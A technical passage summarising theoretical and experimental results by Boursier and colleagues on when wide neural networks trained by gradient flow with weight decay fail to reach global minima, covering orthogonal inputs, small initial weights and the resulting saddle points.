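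In the worst case, the large width is necessary. If all the training inputs are at right angles to each other, a neuron's activation pattern never changes under gradient flow, so the patterns needed for a global minimum must be present from the start. With 40 such inputs, half with positive targets and half with negative, and weak enough weight decay, a network of 1,000 neurons has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching a global minimum.

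Small starting weights make balance easy to achieve, but they can prevent even a very wide network from reaching an optimal solution. Boursier and colleagues construct data sets in three or more dimensions where all the active neurons align with a single direction early in training, although an optimal network needs more than one. If the balanced starting weights are small enough and the decay is weak enough, the network then fits the data almost perfectly but never reaches a global minimum. They prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − (¾)^m for any width m of 2 or more.

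The final network in this case is usually a saddle point, not a local minimum. Neurons that have shrunk to zero could in principle grow in a better direction, but gradient flow leaves them at zero.

In the experiments, this failure raised the sum of squared weights only slightly. With 100 neurons and β = 0.00002, small starting weights led to a sum close to 2. Larger ones led to an optimal network, whose sum was about 1 per cent lower. Boursier and colleagues suspect that networks below the required width also end up with norms only slightly above the minimum, but they have not proved it.
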